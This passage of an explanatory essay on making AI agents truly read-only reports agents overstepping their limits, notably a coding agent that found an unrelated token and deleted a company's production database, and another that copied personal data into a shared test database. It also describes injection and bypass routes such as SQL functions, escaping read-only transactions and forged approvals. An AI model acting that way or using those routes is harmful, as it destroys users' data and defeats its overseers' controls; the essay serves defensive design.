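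Imperfect labels could still prevent a lot of damage. Among the 25 applications that Yao and colleagues examined, 60.7% of pairings currently let a destructive tool run without enforced approval, and that share could fall to 5.4%. But for tools that looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of pairings that require the user's approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who have to approve that many harmless calls may stop reading what they approve.

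### Permission modes in the harness

A harness can check every call before sending it to a server, but most don't by default. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source harnesses and toolkits for building them. In 32 of these, including all 16 toolkits, an ordinary MCP call runs without approval. Seven ask the user first, though one of them, Microsoft's VS Code, doesn't ask for tools labelled read-only. Qwen Code lets a language model decide, and only Codex bases the decision on annotations.

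Codex runs a tool call without asking the user if the tool is labeled non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed system. The closed-system option permits some writes. Suppose the company's server has an `add_comment` tool that only adds a comment to a ticket. Its author can truthfully label it non-destructive and closed, and Codex will then add comments without asking. The rule is meant to prevent damage, so a user who wants no changes needs something stricter. Codex's sandbox won't block these writes, because it covers only Codex's own shell tool.

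Kilo Code, another coding agent, has code, plan and ask modes. In code mode, the default, it sends ordinary MCP calls without approval. In the other two, it asks the user first. Switching to plan mode therefore gives the user a chance to stop the update, but ticket 17 will still close if she approves the call without checking it.

A request for approval also needs somebody to answer it. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex with no user present, it refused the calls that needed approval. Crush, a coding agent that normally asks for approval, approves everything when no user is present. Eubank and colleagues advise customers who schedule unattended checks to pre-approve only the read-only tools each check needs.

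Agentao, the harness that Jin and colleagues describe, has four modes:

| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| read-only | read and search, using only tools flagged as read-only |
| plan | make plans and inspect things, without writing to files, memory or tasks |
| workspace-write | edit files in the project, with approval for broad shell or network actions and no destructive commands |
| full-access | use ordinary tools freely, with some checks on high-risk actions |

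For each call, Agentao goes through a series of tests and stops at the first that applies. In simplified form:

```
1. The call is always unsafe               -> deny
2. The mode is read-only and the tool
   isn't flagged as read-only              -> deny
3. A restriction for this run matches      -> deny
4. A rule set by the user or host matches  -> follow it
5. A rule of the current mode matches      -> follow it
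6. The tool requires confirmation          -> ask
7. None of the above                       -> allow
```

In read-only mode, the second test denies `update_ticket` before Agentao reaches any rule the user once wrote to always allow it. Plan mode has no early test of its own. If its restrictions are ordinary mode rules, as the published procedure suggests, the user's old rule would match first and the call would close the ticket.

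Code makes these decisions, so a prompt injection can't override them. But the second test relies on the tool's read-only flag. If the flag on a tool from an outside server is copied from its `readOnlyHint`, read-only mode is only as reliable as the server author's labeling. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Agentao depends on accurate tool descriptions. They haven't measured how well it enforces its permissions.

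After denying a call, Agentao sends the model a message telling it not to try the same thing another way. Code enforces the denial, but the message is only an instruction. A coding agent with a shell might ignore it and look for another way to close the ticket, much as it might assign to `t._status` after an error about a missing setter.

One of their examples is an agent similar to the support agent. It can look up customers, search a knowledge base, and draft and send replies. The company's rule allows a reply to go out only if the call includes a confidence of at least 0.9. However, the model supplies that number, so an injection could get it to send a reply with a confidence of 0.95. This is the same weakness as `confirm=true`. A rule based on something the model can't set, such as an employee's click, would be much stronger.

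### The tool server

If the harness forwards the call, the server must either carry it out or refuse it. MCP's specification requires servers to have proper access controls. The simplest control is to leave out any code that changes a ticket, which makes the server a facet like F.

Such a server protects the tickets only if its code is correct. Suppose `search_tickets` has a SQL injection flaw, meaning that it pastes the agent's search text directly into a database command. The text could then include a second command that closes ticket 17, and the database would run it if the server's account can write.

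A server that offers both reading and writing has to check who is calling. Knowing that a ticket is number 17 doesn't give a caller the right to change it, just as the file names passed to `cp` gave it no access. The same applies to handles, the identifiers a server returns so that later calls can refer to the same shopping cart or browser window. Under the specification, when callers log in, the server should treat a handle as "a name, not a capability" and check the caller's rights on every call. When they don't log in, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and expire.

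Some servers request confirmation from the user before doing anything destructive. MCP calls this elicitation, and it works only if the harness can show the request to the user. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the registry have no server-side confirmation. In their sample of 1,000 code repositories, 168 tools requested confirmation by default. When the harness couldn't relay the request, 30 of these tools went ahead anyway, 100 accepted a flag that the model could set, and only 38 did not run.

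One server requests confirmation before deleting an entire database, but deletes it anyway if the harness can't relay the request. Another, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation step by default because its developers expect harnesses to provide one. Most harnesses don't, so a destructive call can run without anyone approving it.

### The credential and the database

To reach the tickets, the server logs in to the database with a credential, such as a password or an access token. The company can create an account that may only read and give the server the credential for that account. In Postgres, this looks roughly as follows:

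```sql
GRANT SELECT ON tickets TO support_reader;

-- later, logged in as support_reader:
UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 17;
-- ERROR: permission denied for table tickets
```

The credential only identifies an account. Each time a command arrives, the database checks what that account may do. If the account can only read, the ticket will stay open even if `update_ticket` is on the tool list with a false label and the harness approves everything. It will also stay open if the agent uses `run_sql` or exploits the bug in `search_tickets`.

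A credential that the database limits to reading is closer to a facet than a shortened list of tools is, because its holder can read but can't turn it into a credential with more access. But a credential is text, so an agent that finds one with more access may be able to use that too.

Supabase's MCP server has a read-only setting. If the user adds `read_only=true` to the server's address, every query runs as a read-only Postgres user. A separate setting limits which groups of tools the agent receives. Postgres enforces the limit on queries, but the user's harness supplies the address from its configuration. A coding agent that can edit that configuration might therefore remove `read_only=true` and get a writable connection next time, unless the user's login is limited too.

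Microsoft's security guidance for agents recommends separate roles for reading and writing. When a task requires a write, the agent can receive the stronger role for a limited time and then return to the weaker one. The services behind the tools should check the agent's role on every call, without assuming that the harness has already done so. Microsoft also describes how read-only agents tend to gain broader access. A team gives an agent a read-only role, then decides that the agent should also fix the problems it finds, and grants it more access than the new job requires.

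If the tickets were files, the operating system could enforce read-only access in place of the database. The company could run the server under an account that can read those files but not write to them, or it could open the files for reading and pass the descriptors to the server, as the shell did for `cat`. The kernel would also reject writes from any shell running under the restricted account.

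A database or kernel can't make every distinction the company cares about. It can prevent an account from changing a ticket's status, but it can't check whether the customer asked for the change. If the company wants the agent to close tickets only at a customer's request, the harness or the server has to apply that rule. The database also can't distinguish between agents that log in with the same account. If the support agent shares an account with a program that has to update tickets, the company can't make that account read-only without breaking the program. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity.

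## How a read-only tool can still lead to a write

Suppose the company removes `update_ticket`, which is easy to recognize as a write tool, leaving the support agent with only tools that everyone calls read-only. A call to one of them can still lead to a change if the read has side effects, if the tool accepts commands in a language that can also write, or if the returned text contains a password.

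### Reads that change things

The web has had a definition of a read-only request for decades. Every request a browser sends names a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, defines a method as safe if it is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. This definition covers GET but not POST.

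This definition covers only what the client asks for, so the server may still do more. Most servers add a line to a log for every request, and a click on an advertisement often charges the advertiser. The standard permits both, because the client didn't request these effects and so isn't accountable for them. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Rose suggested that an earlier version of the standard judged safety from the client's side because the client can't know what the server is doing. Shapiro refused to let the EROS kernel trust user-written services for the same reason.

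In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that ran on the user's computer and fetched linked pages before the user clicked on them, so that they would load faster. Two days later Jason Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, warned other developers about it. His company, 37signals, ran a web-based organizer called Backpack, and some of its users had reported that their pages were disappearing. Backpack had ordinary links for deleting things. The accelerator fetched those links along with the others, and the server deleted the pages.

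Backpack asked users to confirm a deletion, but the question came from a script that ran in the browser when someone clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the address without clicking it. The deletions went through because the requests carried the user's login. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that other early users were complaining of broken web applications.

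By HTTP's definition, the applications were at fault, since a GET request shouldn't delete anything. Ian Bicking, a programmer, objected that GET requests could still delete things despite the rule, and that plenty of sites broke it, so he blamed Google for failing to foresee the problem. He noted that Mozilla's browser also fetched pages in advance, but mostly only when a page's code included an instruction to do so.

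Developers could repair their sites in two ways. Freitag's *Potential Problems with Google Web Accelerator* offered code that blocks such advance requests from programs that identify themselves as the accelerator did. Developers could also replace the deletion link with a form that sends a POST request, which prevents deletion by any program that sends only GET requests.

An AI agent with a tool for fetching web pages is in much the same position as the accelerator. Suppose a customer's ticket includes an email with a link that cancels her subscription. Such links often work without a login because the address contains a secret code. If the agent opens the link to find out what the customer is writing about, it may cancel the subscription. The company can run the tool without giving it anyone's login, which prevents changes that require one, but this link would still work. Only the site's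 owner can fix that, by making the link lead to a page with a button to confirm the cancellation.

### Queries that call functions

Many tools that promise read-only access to a database inspect each query before running it. AI2SQL's *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't* describes two common checks. One rejects any query containing a word such as `UPDATE` or `DELETE`. The other works out what type of statement the query is and accepts only `SELECT`, the statement for reading. Suppose that a programmer at the support company once added this function to the ticket database:

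```sql
CREATE FUNCTION close_ticket(n int) RETURNS text
LANGUAGE sql AS $$
  UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed'
  WHERE id = n RETURNING status;
$$;

SELECT close_ticket(17);
```

The last line is a `SELECT` statement and contains none of the forbidden words, so both checks accept it. The function then tries to close the ticket.

Whether the function can close the ticket depends on which account's privileges it runs with. Postgres normally runs a function with the caller's privileges, so the `support_reader` account would get an error. But a programmer can mark a function `SECURITY DEFINER`, which makes Postgres run it with the privileges of the function's owner. `support_reader` could then close the ticket without permission to update the table. Hydra's amplification worked similarly, giving a procedure rights that its caller lacked. An administrator who creates a read-only account should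 also check which functions the account may call.

Built-in functions can also have effects. AWS publishes an MCP server for Postgres with a list of operations to reject in read-only mode. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list left out a function that changes the database's settings. AWS corrected the list in June 2026. A list of forbidden operations fails whenever its author forgets one, which is also the problem with the facet that forwards everything except `close` and `delete`.

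Even a query that calls no functions takes processing time, and some cloud databases charge for the amount of data each query scans. Under HTTP's definition, reasonable use of a safe method shouldn't put an unusual burden on the server, but repeating a slow search a thousand times isn't reasonable use. If an agent's searches slow the ticket store enough, employees can't close tickets.

Reads also change records of what people read. Gruber (2005) complained that Web Accelerator would ruin sites' statistics by requesting pages that nobody looked at. If the support company's website ranks help articles by popularity, an agent that keeps opening one article would push it up the list customers see.

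The company can deal with most of this by limiting how many queries the agent may send in an hour, how long each may run and how much the agent may spend. It can also leave the agent's visits out of its popularity figures. It should keep the access log, though, because it wants each read to add an entry there.

### Tools that accept a language

`read_ticket` takes a ticket number, so a caller can do little more than request the wrong ticket, but `run_sql` takes SQL statements, which can delete data as easily as search it. The same is true of the code passed to a tool that runs shell commands or Python.

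Taking away a coding agent's file-editing tool makes almost no difference if the agent still has a shell. Even shell commands that sound harmless can change files. `find`, which searches for files, can also delete the ones it finds, and `sort` can write its output over an existing file. A developer who wants the agent to read a project without changing it, and so allows only certain commands, would have to check each command's options as well as its name. Joe-E required a similar check of Java's library, method by method.

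It is safer to run the shell under a restricted account or give it a temporary copy of the project, because neither requires anyone to work out what a command will do before running it.

HTTP may soon have a similar problem. A June 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, defines a safe method called QUERY, which carries a query in the body of the request. If a server accepts queries in a language that can be used to change data, calling the method safe won't prevent those changes, so the server's programmers have to block them.

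### The reference server for Postgres

A restriction can fail when it depends on the text it is supposed to restrict, as it did in a widely used MCP server for Postgres. Anthropic released the server in November 2024 as a reference implementation, an example for other developers to follow. It had a tool, intended to be read-only, that ran whatever SQL query it received.

Before running each query, the server started a read-only transaction in Postgres, but it didn't inspect the query. A transaction is a series of commands that the database handles as a unit, and Postgres blocks most writes until a read-only transaction ends. The server ended the transaction itself after running the query.

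A read-only transaction seems better than searching for forbidden words because the database itself refuses writes, but SQL also has commands for ending a transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a server that accepted text containing more than one command, so a query could end the read-only transaction and then make changes. In a test, the researchers deleted every table in a database. An attacker could do this without access to the server by getting an agent to pass on the query.

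Their patch makes the server accept only one command per call, so a query can't end the transaction and then write. It also discards the database connection after each call, because the original server reused connections and one caller's settings carried over to the next. Someone could, for instance, set a time limit so short that other people's queries failed. A read-only account wouldn't prevent this, so Datadog Security Labs recommend using one but call it a partial fix.

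The fix reached users slowly. A security researcher reported the flaw eight days after the release, and a Datadog engineer reported it again in April 2025, with a patch. Anthropic corrected the source code in May and archived the project the same day, but the package that people installed remained unpatched. In August, people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

Other servers have since had similar problems. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in the servers of three widely adopted database projects. It attributed them to missing or faulty checks between the server and the database. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* reports that Maximilian Hildebrand, a penetration tester, bypassed the read-only limits of 14 SQL servers in July 2026. This count is second-hand and doesn't show what share of servers are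 vulnerable.

A flaw of this kind can reach beyond the database. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that text an agent processed could bypass the read-only check in AWS's Postgres server and run operating system commands on the machine hosting the database. The flaw affected customers who hosted Postgres themselves, and AWS had already released a corrected version.

Forkast blames developers for treating checks in the server as if the database enforced them. That seems right, because a program that checks SQL has to interpret every query exactly as the database will, including features the program's author has never used, and one difference may be enough to let a write through.

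### A read-only role, a replica or a snapshot

A better arrangement gives the agent a database in which its queries can't do any harm, whatever they contain. There are three common ways to do this:

| What the agent queries | What protects the tickets | How current are the tickets? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| the live database, through a role that may only read | the database checks the role's privileges for every command | fully | functions that run with their owner's privileges, and load on the live database |
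| a replica | it accepts changes only from the main database | usually a few seconds old | functions that connect to other systems |
| a snapshot | any write affects only the copy | as old as the snapshot | decisions based on old tickets, and functions that connect to other systems |

A role is a database account, such as `support_reader`. AWS (2026) calls a role with minimal privileges the strongest control for its own server. Ending a transaction doesn't give the role any new privileges. AWS also warns against connecting as an administrator, who can bypass some of the database's restrictions.

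A replica is a second database that continually copies changes from the main one. A Postgres replica rejects ordinary writes to its tables from everyone, so even `close_ticket`, which runs with its owner's privileges, would fail there. The agent's slow searches also run on a different machine from the one employees use. But the agent should still have a limited role on the replica, because an administrator's role can run operating system commands from inside Postgres, even on a replica.

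With a snapshot, the agent can have full privileges on the copy, because the company can make another if the agent deletes all the tickets. A snapshot suits an agent that analyzes last month's complaints, but not one that has to tell a customer whether a refund has arrived.

The support agent needs only `search_tickets` and `read_ticket`, so the company shouldn't give it `run_sql`. Datadog Security Labs observe that developers of ordinary applications would never let users submit arbitrary SQL, but that agents often need open-ended tools to be useful. An agent that has to answer unforeseen questions about the data needs something like `run_sql`, and a limited role on a replica is a reasonable way to provide it.

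### When the text contains a credential

Like a password, an API token is text that gives access to whoever has it. A program sends the token with its request to a service. An agent that reads a file containing a token can therefore gain write access if it can also contact the service, for example through a shell with an internet connection.

This happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, where developers test software before customers use it. When a credential there didn't match, the agent's solution was to delete a volume,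 a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

The agent searched for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Somebody at PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups Railway kept on the same volume. When Crane's customers arrived at work on Saturday, they had no records of who was coming to collect a car.

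When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. A model's account of why it did something is weak evidence of the actual cause. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and didn't explicitly mention storage volumes.

Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, according to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Cooper told ABC that the agent had a "fully permission API token" and had used an old route into the system that lacked Railway's usual delay before deletion.

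The credential the agent found was almost certainly a Railway token. Crane and Railway both say it was, and the command Crane published was addressed to Railway's API. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was an AWS key, but he based his article on an interview with the head of a security company that had no part in the incident.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious. As Abdelwahab describes them, these limits restrict where a token works but don't restrict it to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, which is what Crane needed.

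Several limits might have changed the outcome:

| Limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| an instruction not to run destructive commands | none, since the agent already had one |
| no tool for deleting volumes | none, since the agent sent its request from the command line |
| a token valid only for managing domains | Railway refuses the request |
| a token valid only in staging | Railway refuses to delete the production volume |
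| no token in any file the agent can read | the agent has nothing to send |
| a shell that can't connect to Railway | the request never arrives |
| approval from a person, which the agent can't give itself | the deletion stops, if the person reads the request |
| a 48-hour delay before deletion | the deletion begins, but PocketOS can undo it |
| backups stored elsewhere, under the customer's control | the deletion succeeds, but PocketOS loses little data |

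Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and after the incident Railway added the same delay to the API. This is a good fix because it doesn't depend on predicting how the next agent will get a token. But it covers only deletions, and an agent with the same token could presumably have made other harmful changes.

A read-only mode in the agent would have helped only if software enforced it properly. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of this limit, after an agent had deleted files and shut down running programs despite an instruction not to run anything.

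Ugochukwu (2026) points out in *Designing Safe Agent Permissions* that nobody attacked PocketOS. He cites a review of 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents that identified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an autonomous system did damage in live use without any attacker. Defenses against prompt injection wouldn't have prevented these incidents, whereas a token with fewer permissions protects against both attackers and overeager agents.

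### Keeping secrets away from the agent

The simplest fix is to keep tokens and passwords out of anything the agent can read. That includes source code, configuration files and logs, and in the support company's case the tickets, since customers sometimes paste passwords into them. Software can remove strings that look like tokens, but it will miss some secrets because a password in an ordinary sentence is hard to recognize.

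Any token that the agent does find should be of as little use as possible. Ugochukwu recommends tokens that work for one task and expire within minutes, so that an agent can't find a usable one three months later. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth, a common system for issuing tokens, also recommends restricting each token's privileges. It suggests tying a token to a particular client, which must prove it holds a matching private key. A copied token is then useless without the key, though the agent can read the key too if it is stored in a nearby file.

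The company can avoid showing the agent any credential by using a broker, a separate program that holds the token and makes requests on the agent's behalf:

```
agent   -> broker:   add_domain("www.example.com")
broker  -> Railway:  the same request, with the token
Railway -> broker:   result
broker  -> agent:    result, without the token
```

The broker is a facet for a service that uses tokens. The agent can benefit from the token but can't copy it, pass it on or use it for anything the broker doesn't offer. For this to work, the broker has to run where the agent can't read its memory or files, and its error messages mustn't include the token.

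A broker that forwards every request hides the token from the agent but doesn't limit what the agent can do. If PocketOS had used one, the agent could have asked it to delete the volume, and the broker would have attached the token and sent the request. The broker also has to restrict which operations it performs, and PocketOS needed only the ones that add and remove domains.

Railway's remote MCP server has some features of a broker. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and Railway issues short-lived tokens that never need to be stored in a file. The server also has a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent can't go rogue through it is too strong, because a fixed tool can still do damage if it deletes something, and an agent with a shell can still use any older token it finds on the disk.

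### What read-only access can disclose

Read-only access doesn't keep data secret. Evil Martians, a software consultancy, describes a read-only assistant that could return confidential review scores. Removing more write permissions wouldn't have prevented this. The company running such an assistant has to remove the scores from the data the assistant can query, for example by giving it a database view that omits them.

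Privileges should also depend on who is asking. Ugochukwu suggests that an agent see only what both it and the person it is working for are allowed to see. The support agent may be able to read every ticket because it serves all customers, but when it answers one customer's questions, it should search only her tickets. The database can apply that filter before the model receives any data.

Disclosure can happen by accident too. Smith's interviewee described an agent asked to create a sample database for testing. It found a key to a remote server and logged in. It left the original data unchanged but copied real personal information into a test database that the whole team could see.

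Fetching a web page can also disclose information, because the site's owner can see the address the agent requested, and an address can contain text. An agent that reads private tickets and then opens a link written by a stranger may therefore send part of a ticket to that stranger, using only read tools. To prevent this, the company can restrict which sites the agent may contact, or give web access and ticket access to separate agents that can't exchange messages.

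## Changes made through shared state, other agents and people

Suppose the support agent's read tools have no side effects and it never sees a password. Its job still requires it to post summaries to channel S. The refund bot and several employees read those summaries, and they can pay customers and close tickets. An agent with no write tool can therefore change things whenever a reader with write permission acts on what the agent posted.

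### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in `(SYSX)STAT`, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

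The billing records were in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler had a licence for SYSX, so the operating system let it write, and Tymshare lost its billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the user and the licence, and it had no way to specify which one to use. Checking file names wouldn't have helped much, because people had good reasons to send output to other directories, some had legitimate access to SYSX, and BILL wasn't the only sensitive file there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

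Hardy's solution was capabilities. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler has its own capability for the statistics file. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for that file, so can't pass one to the compiler. Miller and colleagues call this property "No Designation Without Authority". `cat` works in a similar way when the shell passes it open files.

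The refund bot B can be a confused deputy too. Suppose a customer falsely claims in ticket 17 that the company charged her twice. A posts the summary "Ticket 17: double charge, customer wants 50 dollars back", and B pays her from account R. Neither the customer nor A has permission to use R, but B does, and it pays because of the claim A passed on.

Hardy's solution doesn't carry over directly, because customers who deserve refunds have no permission to use R either. The company would first have to create a narrower permission. For example, when its billing system finds a double charge, it could issue a voucher valid for one payment of that amount to that customer. A would include the voucher's number in its summary, and B's payment code would check the number with the billing system and ignore the rest of the summary. This would prevent A from inventing a refund, though A could still leave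 out one that a customer deserved.

Agents are also less predictable than Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary by chance, and that a malicious request may be hidden in an email or document. B may handle a hundred test messages correctly and still mishandle the next one.

A's text can reach someone with write permission in several ways:

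| Carrier | What enters | Who holds the write permission | What check could sit between |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared file, memory or queue | a note, a saved summary or a job | whichever agent reads it later | code that records who wrote each entry and limits what entries may contain |
| message to another agent | a request, or text that looks like one | the receiving agent | code that compares each tool call with rules no agent can edit |
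| recommendation to a person | a claim or a proposed action | the person | the original evidence and enough time to read it |

### Shared files, memories and queues

Many agents can save notes for later sessions, and a company may let several agents share those notes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) defines shared memory as lasting information that more than one party can read or write.

Suppose A shares a file of notes with a maintenance agent that can update tickets. On Monday, A reads a ticket containing a prompt injection and saves the note "This customer's tickets are duplicates and should be closed." On Thursday, possibly days after A stopped running, the maintenance agent starts a clean-up job, loads the notes and closes the tickets.

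Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents can influence later agents through the notes they leave, using 20 scenarios and 11 models. They gave the first agent a prompt that led it towards a goal its user hadn't requested, but withheld some means of achieving it. A second agent, which had an ordinary prompt and the missing means, then did an unrelated task with access to the first agent's notes. In one scenario, the first agent had only read tools, and its note led the second to delete the only copy of a team's operating instructions.

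The second agent took the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt described only the agent's values. It never did so when the first agent had an ordinary prompt. The results show that one agent can lead another to take a harmful action, but because an automated search had selected the prompts that worked best, they don't measure how often this would happen in normal use.

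Das and colleagues also tested two defences on scenarios and models where the rate without any defence was 71%. When another model screened each note before the system stored it, the rate fell to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11% rather than zero, because the first agents wrote their notes in ordinary files instead, and later agents sometimes found them.

Screening can fail even when nobody has hidden an instruction in the text. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated 200 matched pairs of online discussions. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. Later agents read a running summary of the discussion along with the message they were answering.

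Every summary passed a standard toxicity filter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the later agents' messages still averaged 0.141 for toxicity after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. Some of this difference came from the messages the agents were answering, but a gap of 0.097 remained when they saw only the summary.

Rewriting the finished summaries left most of that gap, while cleaning hostile messages before the system summarized them almost eliminated it. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and measured tone rather than actions. Still, it suggests that the support company should check both the tickets before A summarizes them and the summaries.

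Biases don't always spread between agents through shared memory. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) stored answers that a biased grader had selected for their length, then had other agents consult them. The preference for length affected an older DeepSeek model but had no measurable effect on a newer DeepSeek model or on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for citing authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. *Always-On Agents* cites this work as evidence that no level of contamination is safe, which is too broad given the results for newer models. However, the experiments were small, and the Claude result comes from a single run.

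A shared memory needs separate checks on what agents may store and on what they may do based on stored entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that the system authenticate the source of every entry, check that the source may write it, and keep a record of the entry's origin even after it is summarized. These records would show that the note about duplicate tickets came from A, which has no permission to close tickets. The maintenance agent's harness could then refuse to close a ticket if that note is the only reason to close it.

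The survey also describes how a system can handle an unverified note that somebody has already completed a check, such as "the manager approved this". The system skips the check only if it finds a receipt written by the trusted software that carries out actions.

A queue of jobs is easier to control than a file of notes, because each job can have a fixed form. If a refund queue accepts only ticket numbers, an agent can't add an instruction to it. But the agent can still choose the wrong ticket, so the program that processes the queue has to look up whether a refund is due.

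### Another agent that takes text as an instruction

An agent can also send its text directly to another agent. In an example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had asked only for a summary. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service makes the payment because it can verify who is calling but can't detect that the request came from an email.

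*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent without a permission may be able to start a new agent that has it. A company that lets a read-only agent launch helpers should therefore limit the helpers' permissions too. Otherwise, the agent can have a helper close a ticket it can't close itself.

Some models are more likely than others to follow a request of this kind. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests on 27 models in which injected text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of tests and the 15 flagship models in 19%. A company that handles thousands of refunds a day may well choose a cheaper model for B.

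The company could put a reviewing agent between A and B, but text can mislead a reviewer too. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which one agent gathered information, a second approved or rejected the proposed action, and a third component carried it out. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

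One test replaced the reviewer with code that always forged an approval. Without further checks, the system carried out every unsafe action. It carried out none when it also required a signed token and compared each action with a separate policy. An attacker who had the signing key could get past the signature check, because a signature proves only that somebody with the key approved the action. The policy check would still block any action the policy didn't allow.

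The test assumed that the reviewer had failed, so it doesn't show how often reviewers fail. The policy, a handwritten list of actions and the resources each could use, classified all 60 tasks correctly. Writing such a list for a whole company would be harder.

When Safin and colleagues put a false claim of prior approval in a document, a working reviewer approved no unsafe tasks, but the claim led it to reject about half of the legitimate ones. Using another model to remove such claims before the review reduced that share to 7%. The reviewer then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped all of them.

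For a refund bot, the policy can be quite specific. Mellafe Zuvic examined three popular toolkits for building agents and found that all of them let developers limit which tools an agent has, but that none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed. An agent with a refund tool can therefore fill in any amount and any account. His own program, ScopeGate, checks each call as follows:

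```
1. The policy doesn't list the tool          -> deny
2. A restricted value, such as the account,
   isn't on the approved list                -> deny
3. The amount is above the limit or invalid  -> deny
4. The call needs a key that identifies
   repeats, and the key is missing           -> deny
5. None of the above                         -> allow
```

The approved accounts and limits have to come from people or ordinary software, never from a model's output. Otherwise, an injection that changes the account in the call could also add that account to the approved list. In tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An early version had accepted "not a number" as an amount because it only checked whether the amount exceeded the limit.

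This kind of check would stop B from paying a stranger or paying too much, but it wouldn't stop the refund for ticket 17, where the customer is real, the account is hers and the amount is within the limit. To catch that, the payment code would have to check the billing records for the double charge.

### A person who follows a recommendation

The company could replace B with an employee who reads A's summaries and decides which refunds to pay. She would have permission to use R, and A's recommendation would influence how she uses it.

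*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considers an extreme case of read-only access. Its "Oracle AI" is far more intelligent than people but can act on the world only by answering questions. It has no write tool, but people ask it questions because they intend to use the answers. If the system has goals of its own, it can choose answers that lead people to advance those goals. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

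Part of the argument applies to much weaker systems. If A's summaries never changed what anyone did, the company would have no reason to pay for them. So the company can't remove A's influence on its employees without making A useless. It can only make bad influence easier to notice and resist.

Having a person in between does help with that. B might pay a thousand invented refunds within minutes, whereas an employee would start asking questions after a few dozen. She can refuse a refund, and the company can ask her afterwards why she approved one. She also knows things that aren't in the text, such as that the billing system was down on the day of the supposed double charge.

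People often follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists graded breast scans alongside suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. They graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

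Grading a scan is harder than checking a charge against a billing record, so an employee approving refunds should do better than this if she checks. But she may stop checking after a few hundred correct summaries. The company can make checking easier by showing her the original ticket and the customer's payments next to the summary. It could also ask for her decision before showing A's recommendation, at least for large refunds, and occasionally insert a false request to see whether anyone catches it.

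A delay before money leaves the account, like the one Railway added before deletions, would also help. The most important decisions to review are those that nobody can undo.

### How GitHub separates reading from writing

In Agentic Workflows, a system from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, the agent only reads, and separate jobs make changes based on its output. The system restricts which changes are possible.

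Suppose a programmer wants an agent to answer new issues, which are reports or requests that users post about a project, and to sort them with labels. The workflow's settings might include the following:

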